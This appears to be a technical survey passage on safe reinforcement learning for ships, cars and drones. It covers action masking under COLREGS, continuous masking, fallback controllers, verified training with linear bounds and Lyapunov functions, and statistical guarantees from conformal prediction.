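Ships must avoid collisions and also follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). In a crossing, for example, one ship must give way with a clear turn to the right while the other holds its course and speed. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) wrote these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events, and enforced them by masking.

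Their simulated container ship is 175 m long and picks one of 49 commands. One command hands control to an emergency controller, and the rest combine an acceleration with a turning rate. (The seven accelerations and seven turning rates they list would already give 49 combinations without the emergency command.) The mask depends on the situation:

1. If no rule applies, the policy can use every ordinary command.
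2. If the ship has to hold its course, the mask leaves only the command for zero acceleration and zero turning.
3. If the ship has to give way, the filter considers turns in the required direction that change the heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. It builds manoeuvres of up to 200 seconds from them and keeps the turns that end the risk of collision.
4. If the other ship could reach this ship's path within 180 seconds by any movement within assumed limits on speed and acceleration, only the emergency command remains.

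The experiments used three kinds of agent trained with PPO: one given no information about the rules, one rewarded for following them, and one with the mask. The test set had 600 invented encounters.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Reward for following rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Reward, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
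| Mask from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

Rewarding good behaviour barely reduced the violations. Adding the mask after training removed them but nearly halved the share of runs that reached the goal, probably because the mask led the ship into situations that the policy had seldom seen. On 49 encounters taken from real traffic data, adding the mask after training lowered that share by only about 2 percentage points. Those encounters were easier, and even the agents without a mask collided in only 0.41 per cent of runs, so the absence of collisions with the mask is weak evidence that it prevents them.

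The proof covers the rules as formalised, for two ships in open water. It does not guarantee that the emergency manoeuvre avoids a collision. COLREGS requires the ship to minimise the risk but does not define what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff designed a reasonable manoeuvre and observed no collisions. With three or more ships, the regulations can conflict, for instance requiring a ship to hold its course for one ship and turn for another.

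They chose discrete commands because the filter can search a short list of manoeuvres while the ship is under way. Other maritime projects have made the same choice. *Sim2Sea* (2026) checks 18 candidate headings and removes those that would lead to a collision within a set time. This masking roughly halved the training needed in congested waters. If it removed all 18 headings, the formula for the remaining probabilities would divide by zero, so the ship also needs a fallback. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025) found masking crucial for learning routes on a hexagonal grid, but lists the poor match between discrete commands and continuous autopilot controls as a limitation.

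### Masking continuous commands

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended continuous masking beyond boxes. At each step, an optimisation finds a large zonotope of commands that all keep the vehicle in its safe states. On a quadrotor with two coupled thrusts, the optimisation often had no solution when the set had to be a box.

They then compared three ways of confining the policy to the zonotope. The *ray mask* moves each request towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to its distance from that centre. For the car, the centre is 5.25 m/s². A request for 1 lies 81 per cent of the way from there to 0, so the mask applies the command 81 per cent of the way from 5.25 to 2.5, about 3.02. With the *generator mask*, the network outputs the zonotope's variables, each between −1 and 1, instead of a command. The *distributional mask* cuts off the unsafe part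 of the policy's bell curve and draws a command from the rest. The table shows results for PPO on a task with one obstacle and on the two-thrust quadrotor.

| Filter | Reward, obstacle | Reward, quadrotor | Training time, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −71.0 | −0.80 | 1.0 h |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | 2.8 h |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | 3.1 h |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | 2.5 h |
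| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | 4.1 h |

Masking clearly beat replacement on the obstacle task and roughly matched it on the quadrotor, so the earlier ranking does not hold for these tasks. Most of the extra time went into computing the safe sets. The distributional mask scales badly because it draws each command by a random walk. On a walking robot with six commands, training with this mask took about 60 hours instead of 21 minutes.

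Masking requires the set of safe commands to be convex, meaning that any command between two safe ones is also safe. A car close to an obstacle in the middle of the road may have two separate ranges of safe steering, one to the left and one to the right, and the mask can cover only one of them. Projection can use both, but the nearest safe command jumps from one side to the other as the requested steering crosses the midpoint between them. The filtered command can therefore jump even when the policy is continuous, which makes it sensitive to sensor errors near that point.

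### Learning on a real robot with a fallback

A filter that works from the first step allows training on a physical machine. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) did this with a four-legged robot in *Real-DRL*, using a learning agent with continuous actions and a fallback controller based on a physical model. Krasowski and colleagues also mention a projection filter on a physical F1TENTH car, the type of model racing car that Ivanov and colleagues studied.

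*Real-DRL* switches to a fallback based on the robot's state instead of the requested command. For each safety limit c, the fallback takes over at ηc, where η is between 0 and 1. For example, with a sideways limit of 1 m and η = 0.6, it takes over at 0.6 m, leaving 0.4 m to allow for computing time, communication delays and slow motors. The fallback has to keep the robot within 1 m, use only permitted commands and bring it back inside 0.6 m before returning control. Switching based on state avoids computing a safe set of commands, but also overrides requests near the limit that would have been safe.

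The agent learns from the fallback's actions as well as its own. Mao and colleagues store the two kinds of experience separately and train on more of the fallback's when the robot is close to its limits. In their example, each update uses five samples, so a robot halfway up the danger scale would train on three from the fallback and two of its own.

### When the guarantee fails

The car's filter assumes that full braking delivers 8 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, but the filter permits coasting until 27 m. Braking from 26.37 m, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s with any of the three filters. The model can be inexact, but its range of predictions must include everything the real vehicle can do. The measured state must also be accurate within known limits. A laser beam that reflects off a shiny wall would mislead the filter as it misled the racing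 car's network.

The vehicle must also have a fallback in every state it can reach. The guarantee is proved by induction. If the vehicle starts in a safe state, and every permitted command leads to a state with another permitted command, it will always have a permitted command available. The guarantee no longer holds if the vehicle starts outside the safe set, and it can also fail if the surroundings change in a way the model leaves out, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier fallback designs for assuming that the physical model stays valid in conditions such as freezing rain. Their own fallback is designed to adapt in real time.

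The filter must also respond in time. At 20 m/s, a 50 ms delay uses up 1 m of the car's 1.37 m of spare distance. Engineers can allow for such delays by making the filter more cautious, but a very cautious filter may permit only trivial behaviour, such as staying parked at the side of the road. Marzari and colleagues report that runtime shielding has so far worked mostly in small, discrete problems.

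### Who chose the command?

After an incident, the car's log may show braking at 2.5 m/s² when the policy's output was 1 m/s². A feature attribution for the network then explains a command that the car never carried out. An attribution for the network and filter together is correct but mostly describes the filter. Under the barrier condition above, one more metre of distance lowers the minimum braking by 4 m/s², regardless of what the policy has learned. A surrogate tree fitted to the applied commands would also mix the policy's behaviour with the filter's.

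With replacement and projection, logging the requested command, the safe set and the applied command separately is enough to distinguish most of the policy's effects from the filter's, because these methods do not change safe requests. The effects are harder to separate with rescaling, which changes nearly every command whenever the safe range is narrower than the full range.

Discrete masking makes some decisions easiest to explain. If the car braked at 4 m/s² instead of coasting, it was because the filter had removed coasting from the available commands. The policy then chose 4 m/s² over 8. But the scores of a masked deep Q-network cannot show how bad coasting would have been, because the agent never tries a removed command during training and the maximum in the update excludes it too.

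## Training drone and car controllers together with a safety proof

An action filter guards a network that nobody has proved safe. The alternative is to train the network so that a verifier can prove it safe afterwards, which can save a lot of computation. For the wheeled robot in the 2026 tool comparison, the controller trained on sets of states passed verification within seconds, whereas CORA could verify the ordinary controller only by repeatedly splitting the set of states, as Sasaki and colleagues note.

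This kind of training recomputes the bounds after every change to the weights, so they must be quick to compute. Many studies use α,β-CROWN for this, which won the 2026 open-loop competition.

### Enclosing a network between two lines

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the tool works. Suppose the input x to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 2. The unit's graph bends at zero, and two straight lines enclose it:

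$$\alpha x\ \le\ \max(0,x)\ \le\ \tfrac23(x+1),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. If x never changes sign, the unit is linear, so the bounds add no error.

Suppose the vehicle's next state is ReLU(x) − x/2, where x is between −1 and 2. The first term comes from the network and the second from the vehicle's own motion. The true values range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and gives −1 to 2.5. Linear bounds on ReLU(x) can instead be combined with −x/2 before computing the range. The upper bound becomes x/6 + 2/3, which is at most 1. The lower bound becomes (α − ½)x, where α is the slope of the line below ReLU(x). Its minimum is 0 if α is ½ but −0.5 if α is 1, so the tool can tighten its bounds by searching for better slopes.

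For deeper networks, it works backwards from the output. Call the value above y, and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(y − 0.4). The input to this unit ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, so its upper line is 0.6y. Substituting the upper line for y gives

$$\max(0,\,y-0.4)\ \le\ 0.6\,y\ \le\ 0.6\Big(\frac{x}{6}+\frac23\Big)=0.1x+0.4$$

This is at most 0.6, the true maximum, whereas interval arithmetic gives 2.1. A negative weight would require the lower line for y instead. Star sets also track how the output depends on the input, but the exact method splits into cases at every ReLU whose input could be either negative or positive. Linear bounds introduce some error at those ReLUs instead of splitting, and one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

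If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the input range. Splitting at zero makes the first ReLU linear on each half, so the choice of α no longer matters. With several inputs, the tool often splits the one with the largest product of slope and width, since that input contributes most to the spread of the bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once.

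Products, sines and divisions have enclosing lines too, so the vehicle's equations can go into the same calculation as the network.

### Fifty steps among obstacles

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) use these bounds during reinforcement learning. In their main example, a drone must reach a goal quickly, with a proof that it hits no obstacle and does not tilt too far during the first 50 steps. They also train one car to follow a lane and another to avoid moving obstacles. All the policies have continuous actions.

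Training starts from a policy that an existing safe reinforcement learning method has already produced. The proof horizon then grows one stage at a time:

1. Divide the starting states into boxes and bound where the vehicle can be after k steps from each box.
2. If the bounds for a box touch an unsafe region, add a penalty to the training objective and keep training until none do or the attempts run out.
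3. Store the boxes that came close to an unsafe region, so that later training does not undo the earlier steps.
4. Move on to a longer horizon.

The penalty measures how far the bounds reach into an obstacle. One of the drone's obstacles extends from 0.6 to 0.7 m. If the computed range of positions is 0.4 to 0.63 m, the penalty is (0.63 − 0.6) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.009. Training can reduce the penalty by making the controller steer the drone further away, or by making its commands less sensitive to the state, which shrinks the computed range. Ordinary training on crashes does not reward this lower sensitivity.

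Bounding the states over many steps at once means analysing a very deep chain of networks. Wu and colleagues therefore stop at intermediate steps, enclose the possible states in a box and continue from that box. For lane following over 20 steps, this cut 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25.

Some starting boxes usually remain unproved. The method groups them by the obstacle they might hit, trains a separate copy of the policy for each group, and repeats this until every box has a controller with a proof. The vehicle uses the controller that matches its starting state for the whole run. Having several controllers was most useful for the drone that moves in three dimensions, where a single controller could be verified for only 74.7 per cent of the starting boxes.

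Choosing a controller at the start can also avoid the problem of the obstacle in the middle of the road. Each controller can be continuous, yet vehicles that start close together can pass the obstacle on different sides. Because the vehicle chooses only once, later sensor errors cannot change the choice, but the vehicle also cannot switch controllers if an obstacle moves unexpectedly.

| Task | Steps proved from every start | Best of six other methods | Reward | Best reward among the others |
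|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car, moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Drone in a vertical plane, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in a vertical plane, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The other methods include PPO with penalties for unsafe behaviour and a method based on control barrier functions. Their short horizons were due partly to loose bounds and partly to actual failures. Wu and colleagues tested ten million starting states per task and found failures with each of these methods on every task, but none with their own controllers, even over 500 steps. Requiring the proof lowered reward only slightly, except in lane following.

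The drones receive a command every 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. The 15-step proof covers only the beginning of a flight, but it isn't trivial, because the drone can start 5 cm above an obstacle and would fall 44 cm in that time.

The proofs are also about a simplified vehicle, because Wu and colleagues replace the equations of motion with a small ReLU network. For the drone in a vertical plane, this network has two layers of six units. They do not bound the difference between the network and the equations, so a proof that holds for the network could fail for the drone.

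### A quantity that falls at every step

A proof for 50 steps does not cover later steps. A proof based on a *Lyapunov function* V has no such limit. V works like a measure of energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed percentage at every step, the vehicle must approach the target, however many steps that takes.

Take a vehicle whose offset x from its target grows by 20 per cent per step if nobody corrects it:

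$$x'=1.2x+u$$

The command u = −0.9x gives x′ = 0.3x, so each step shrinks any error to 0.3 of its size and reduces V = x² to 9 per cent of its value. Checking one step from every state is enough, so no errors build up over time.

Real commands have limits. If u must stay between −1 and 1, a vehicle at x = 4 still moves inwards, to 3.8, but one at x = 6 moves out to 6.2. Control engineers call the set of starting states from which the controller can bring the vehicle back the *region of attraction*, and here it contains only offsets smaller than 5.

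The verifier works on a box B of states and looks at the part where V is below some level ρ. For every x in B, it has to show that

$$V(x)\ge\rho\quad\text{or}\quad\Big(V(x')\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x'\in B\Big)$$

where κ is a small positive number. States with V above ρ are exempt. From all the others, V has to fall and the vehicle has to stay in the box, so its next state also has V below ρ and the argument repeats forever. In the example, V = x² passes with ρ = 16 and κ = 0.09.

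### Why three commands cannot settle at zero

Now suppose u can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the controller always picks the command that brings the next state closest to zero. From any start between −5 and 5, the offset eventually comes within 0.5 and stays there, but it generally doesn't settle. Starting from 0.1, the best command is 0 for eight steps, and the offset grows to 0.43. The command −1 then moves it to −0.48, and it starts growing again. A few starts, such as 5/6, land exactly on zero.

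No choice of V can fix this, because close to zero the controller can only let the offset grow or move the vehicle almost a full unit away. A proof for this vehicle can only show the weaker result that the offset enters a small range and stays there. Commands in steps of 0.1 would shrink that range to within 0.05 of zero. That may be enough in practice, but settling at zero from every nearby start requires continuous commands. The difference between discrete and continuous commands disappears if the vehicle is stable on its own. With x′ = 0.8x + u, for example, the command 0 is enough near the target.

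Real-valued commands also suit this kind of training because a small change in a weight slightly changes the command and therefore the bounds, so training can follow the gradient. Choosing the highest-scoring command from a list gives no useful gradient, because the choice stays the same as the weights change until it switches abruptly to another command.

With control barrier functions, a continuous range of commands need not make the check harder. The verifier has to show that in every state some permitted command meets the barrier condition. If the condition is linear in the command, the best command is always at a corner of the permitted range. Li and colleagues therefore check only the corners, of which there are two for a brake and 16 for a drone with four motors.

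### Verified regions for a car and a quadrotor

The usual way to train a controller and its Lyapunov function together is to search for states that break the condition, train on them, and repeat. This removes the counterexamples that the search finds, but the verifier's bounds may still be loose. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bounds directly. They divide the states into boxes and split a box whenever its bound fails. For a quadrotor in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. The verifier then starts from these boxes.

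The table compares this with *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which trains on counterexamples. The car has to follow a path, and its box covers 3 m to either side and nearly every heading. The percentages are the share of each box inside the proved region, calculated from the published volumes.

| Vehicle | Trained on counterexamples | Trained on bounds |
|---|---|---|
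| Car, tighter steering limit | 29%, 34 s | 39%, 3.6 s |
| Car, looser steering limit | 51%, 39 s | 58%, 3.0 s |
| Quadrotor, exact state known | 0.06%, 1.1 h | 1.0%, 49 s |
| Quadrotor, state estimated from sensors | 0.0007%, 8.9 h | 0.11%, 0.8 h |

These times exclude training, which took 1.5 hours for the quadrotor with a known state and 2 hours for the one with sensors. Li and colleagues report a fivefold speedup for a quadrotor in a vertical plane, compared with about 80-fold in the table. They do not give the times used to calculate their speedup, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

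The quadrotor's verified region grew about 16-fold in volume, but with six state variables, that makes it only about 1.6 times as wide if it grew equally in every direction. The quadrotor with sensors is more realistic because it measures its surroundings with six laser rays and has to estimate its state. Its proof includes the estimation errors, which brings the number of variables to eight, and the verifier had to examine 2.7 billion boxes.

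A state outside the proved region may still be safe. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), an earlier study that also covered a quadrotor in three dimensions, a simulated quadrotor recovered from starting states well outside the region. The proof guarantees that the vehicle returns to a target, but not that it avoids obstacles on the way unless the whole region is free of them.

The networks in this line of work are often very small. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses four layers of eight units for a car that follows a circle at 2 m/s, and two layers of eight for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

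### Building the policy from linear formulas

Another option is to choose a type of policy that needs no approximation. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divide the states into boxes and train a network that outputs the coefficients of a linear formula for each box. In one box of their two-variable example, the command is approximately

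$$u=-0.17-1.74\,x_1-1.82\,x_2$$

The linear model trees for the docking ship also had a formula for each region, but they only approximated a network. Here the formulas are the policy, so a proof about them applies directly to it. Algorithms such as DDPG can train the network as usual. Tian and colleagues report verification up to 438 times faster than for ordinary networks, with similar rewards.

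The actions are continuous, but the policy can jump at the edge of a box. In the example, the command changes from about −0.17 to −0.28 as x₁ crosses zero near the point where the four boxes meet. The analysis has to split there, as it would for a discrete-action agent. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 boxes.

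### The distance to a racing drone

The quadrotor in the 2026 tool comparison is probably the best indication of what can now be proved about a complete flight model. Its network has about 9,300 weights, nearly as many as MonoRace's, so network size is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a racing policy that receives an estimated state. Current proof methods are still far from handling SkyDreamer, which has a much larger network and works from images.

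| Quadrotor | State variables | Commands per second | Steps covered | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, vertical plane | 6 | 50 | 50 | 1 s |
| Wu and colleagues, three dimensions | 12 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 s |
| 2026 tool comparison | 12 | 10 | 50 | 5 s |
| MonoRace's fastest race (no proof) | 17, plus camera and filter | 500 | 8,280 | 16.56 s |

The longest horizon in the table comes from an easy flight. The quadrotor starts level, within 0.4 m of a fixed point and moving at no more than 0.4 m/s in any direction, and has to climb about a metre. There are no obstacles, the network receives the exact state, and its commands set the thrust and turning forces instantly. MonoRace, by contrast, commands the motors, which take time to respond.

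A racing drone can't issue commands less often to shorten the proof, because at 28 m/s and ten commands a second it would fly 2.8 m between decisions. A proof can still cover many steps when the system has few state variables. CORA took under four minutes to verify ten seconds of control for a pole balanced on a cart, a system with four state variables. That is 500 steps if the stated delay of 0.02 seconds is the time between commands. However, the proof required a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies.

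Composing short proofs, as Ivanov and colleagues did for track segments, might allow a safety proof to cover longer drone flights. Each gate could have an entry region and an exit region. The difficulty would be keeping each exit region small enough to fit inside the next gate's entry region at racing speed, even with camera errors.

### Statistical guarantees for unknown vehicles

Every proof so far needs a model of the vehicle. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) learn this model from recorded runs, then use *conformal prediction* to turn its past errors into an error margin for new predictions.

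Suppose a network predicts a drone's position one second ahead, and engineers record the prediction error in 1,000 test flights. They sort the errors and take the 901st smallest, say 6 cm. If a new flight comes from the same conditions, its error will be at most 6 cm with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This holds for any error distribution and even for a poor model, though a poor model gives a wider margin.

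A whole flight requires a margin at every step. Dividing the permitted 10 per cent among 50 steps leaves 0.2 per cent for each, so the margin becomes the 999th smallest of the 1,000 errors. Another method weights the errors at different steps and sets one margin for the largest weighted error. The two methods mostly gave similar results in the experiments.

The verifier then checks whether the predicted path, widened by these margins, stays clear of every unsafe region. Training rewards narrow margins and safe paths, and lengthens the horizon in stages, much as Wu and colleagues do. To cover starting states that nobody tested, Ma and colleagues check N random starts and count the number V that pass. Their lower limit on the probability of a safe run is

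$$\left(\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\eta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\eta)$$

Here α is the permitted chance of a prediction error beyond the margins, and η is the chance of an unlucky sample of starts. They use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05. Even if every start passes, the result is

$$(1-0.030)\times0.9\times0.95\approx0.83$$

The guarantee therefore cannot exclude a failure in 17 per cent of runs, however good the controller is. A smaller α would lower this figure but require more data. Limiting the total chance of error over 50 steps to 0.1 per cent, divided equally among the steps, would take at least 49,999 test flights. With that minimum number, the margin at each step would be the largest error seen.

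The formula also assumes that the 90 per cent figure applies to each starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. This is probably not a serious problem, because adding the two chances of failure requires only the average figure and still gives a lower limit of about 87 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence in the sample of starts.

A reachability proof covers every starting state in a set, including the worst, while the statistical limit covers only a randomly chosen run. All the failures could therefore come from a small group of starting states, such as those in the narrow band in front of an obstacle. The limit also stops applying if conditions change, so flights recorded in still air give no guarantee in wind, and a retrained policy needs new calibration flights. However, the statistical method handles random disturbances and vehicles without known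 equations. Ma and colleagues applied it to a simulated car task with 72 state variables, far more than the methods in the Lyapunov studies can handle.

A high limit does not mean the controller is useful. In the drone tasks, two of the competing methods also had strong guarantees over long horizons, but their drones had learned to stay almost in place.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should aim to prove limits on failure rates, because proving safety in every situation is impractical for vehicles in open traffic. That seems right for cars that share the road with people, whose behaviour has no tight bounds. But the rates the paper cites as acceptable are very low, such as one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft. Random testing alone would need about three billion failure-free hours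 to show this rate with 95 per cent confidence.
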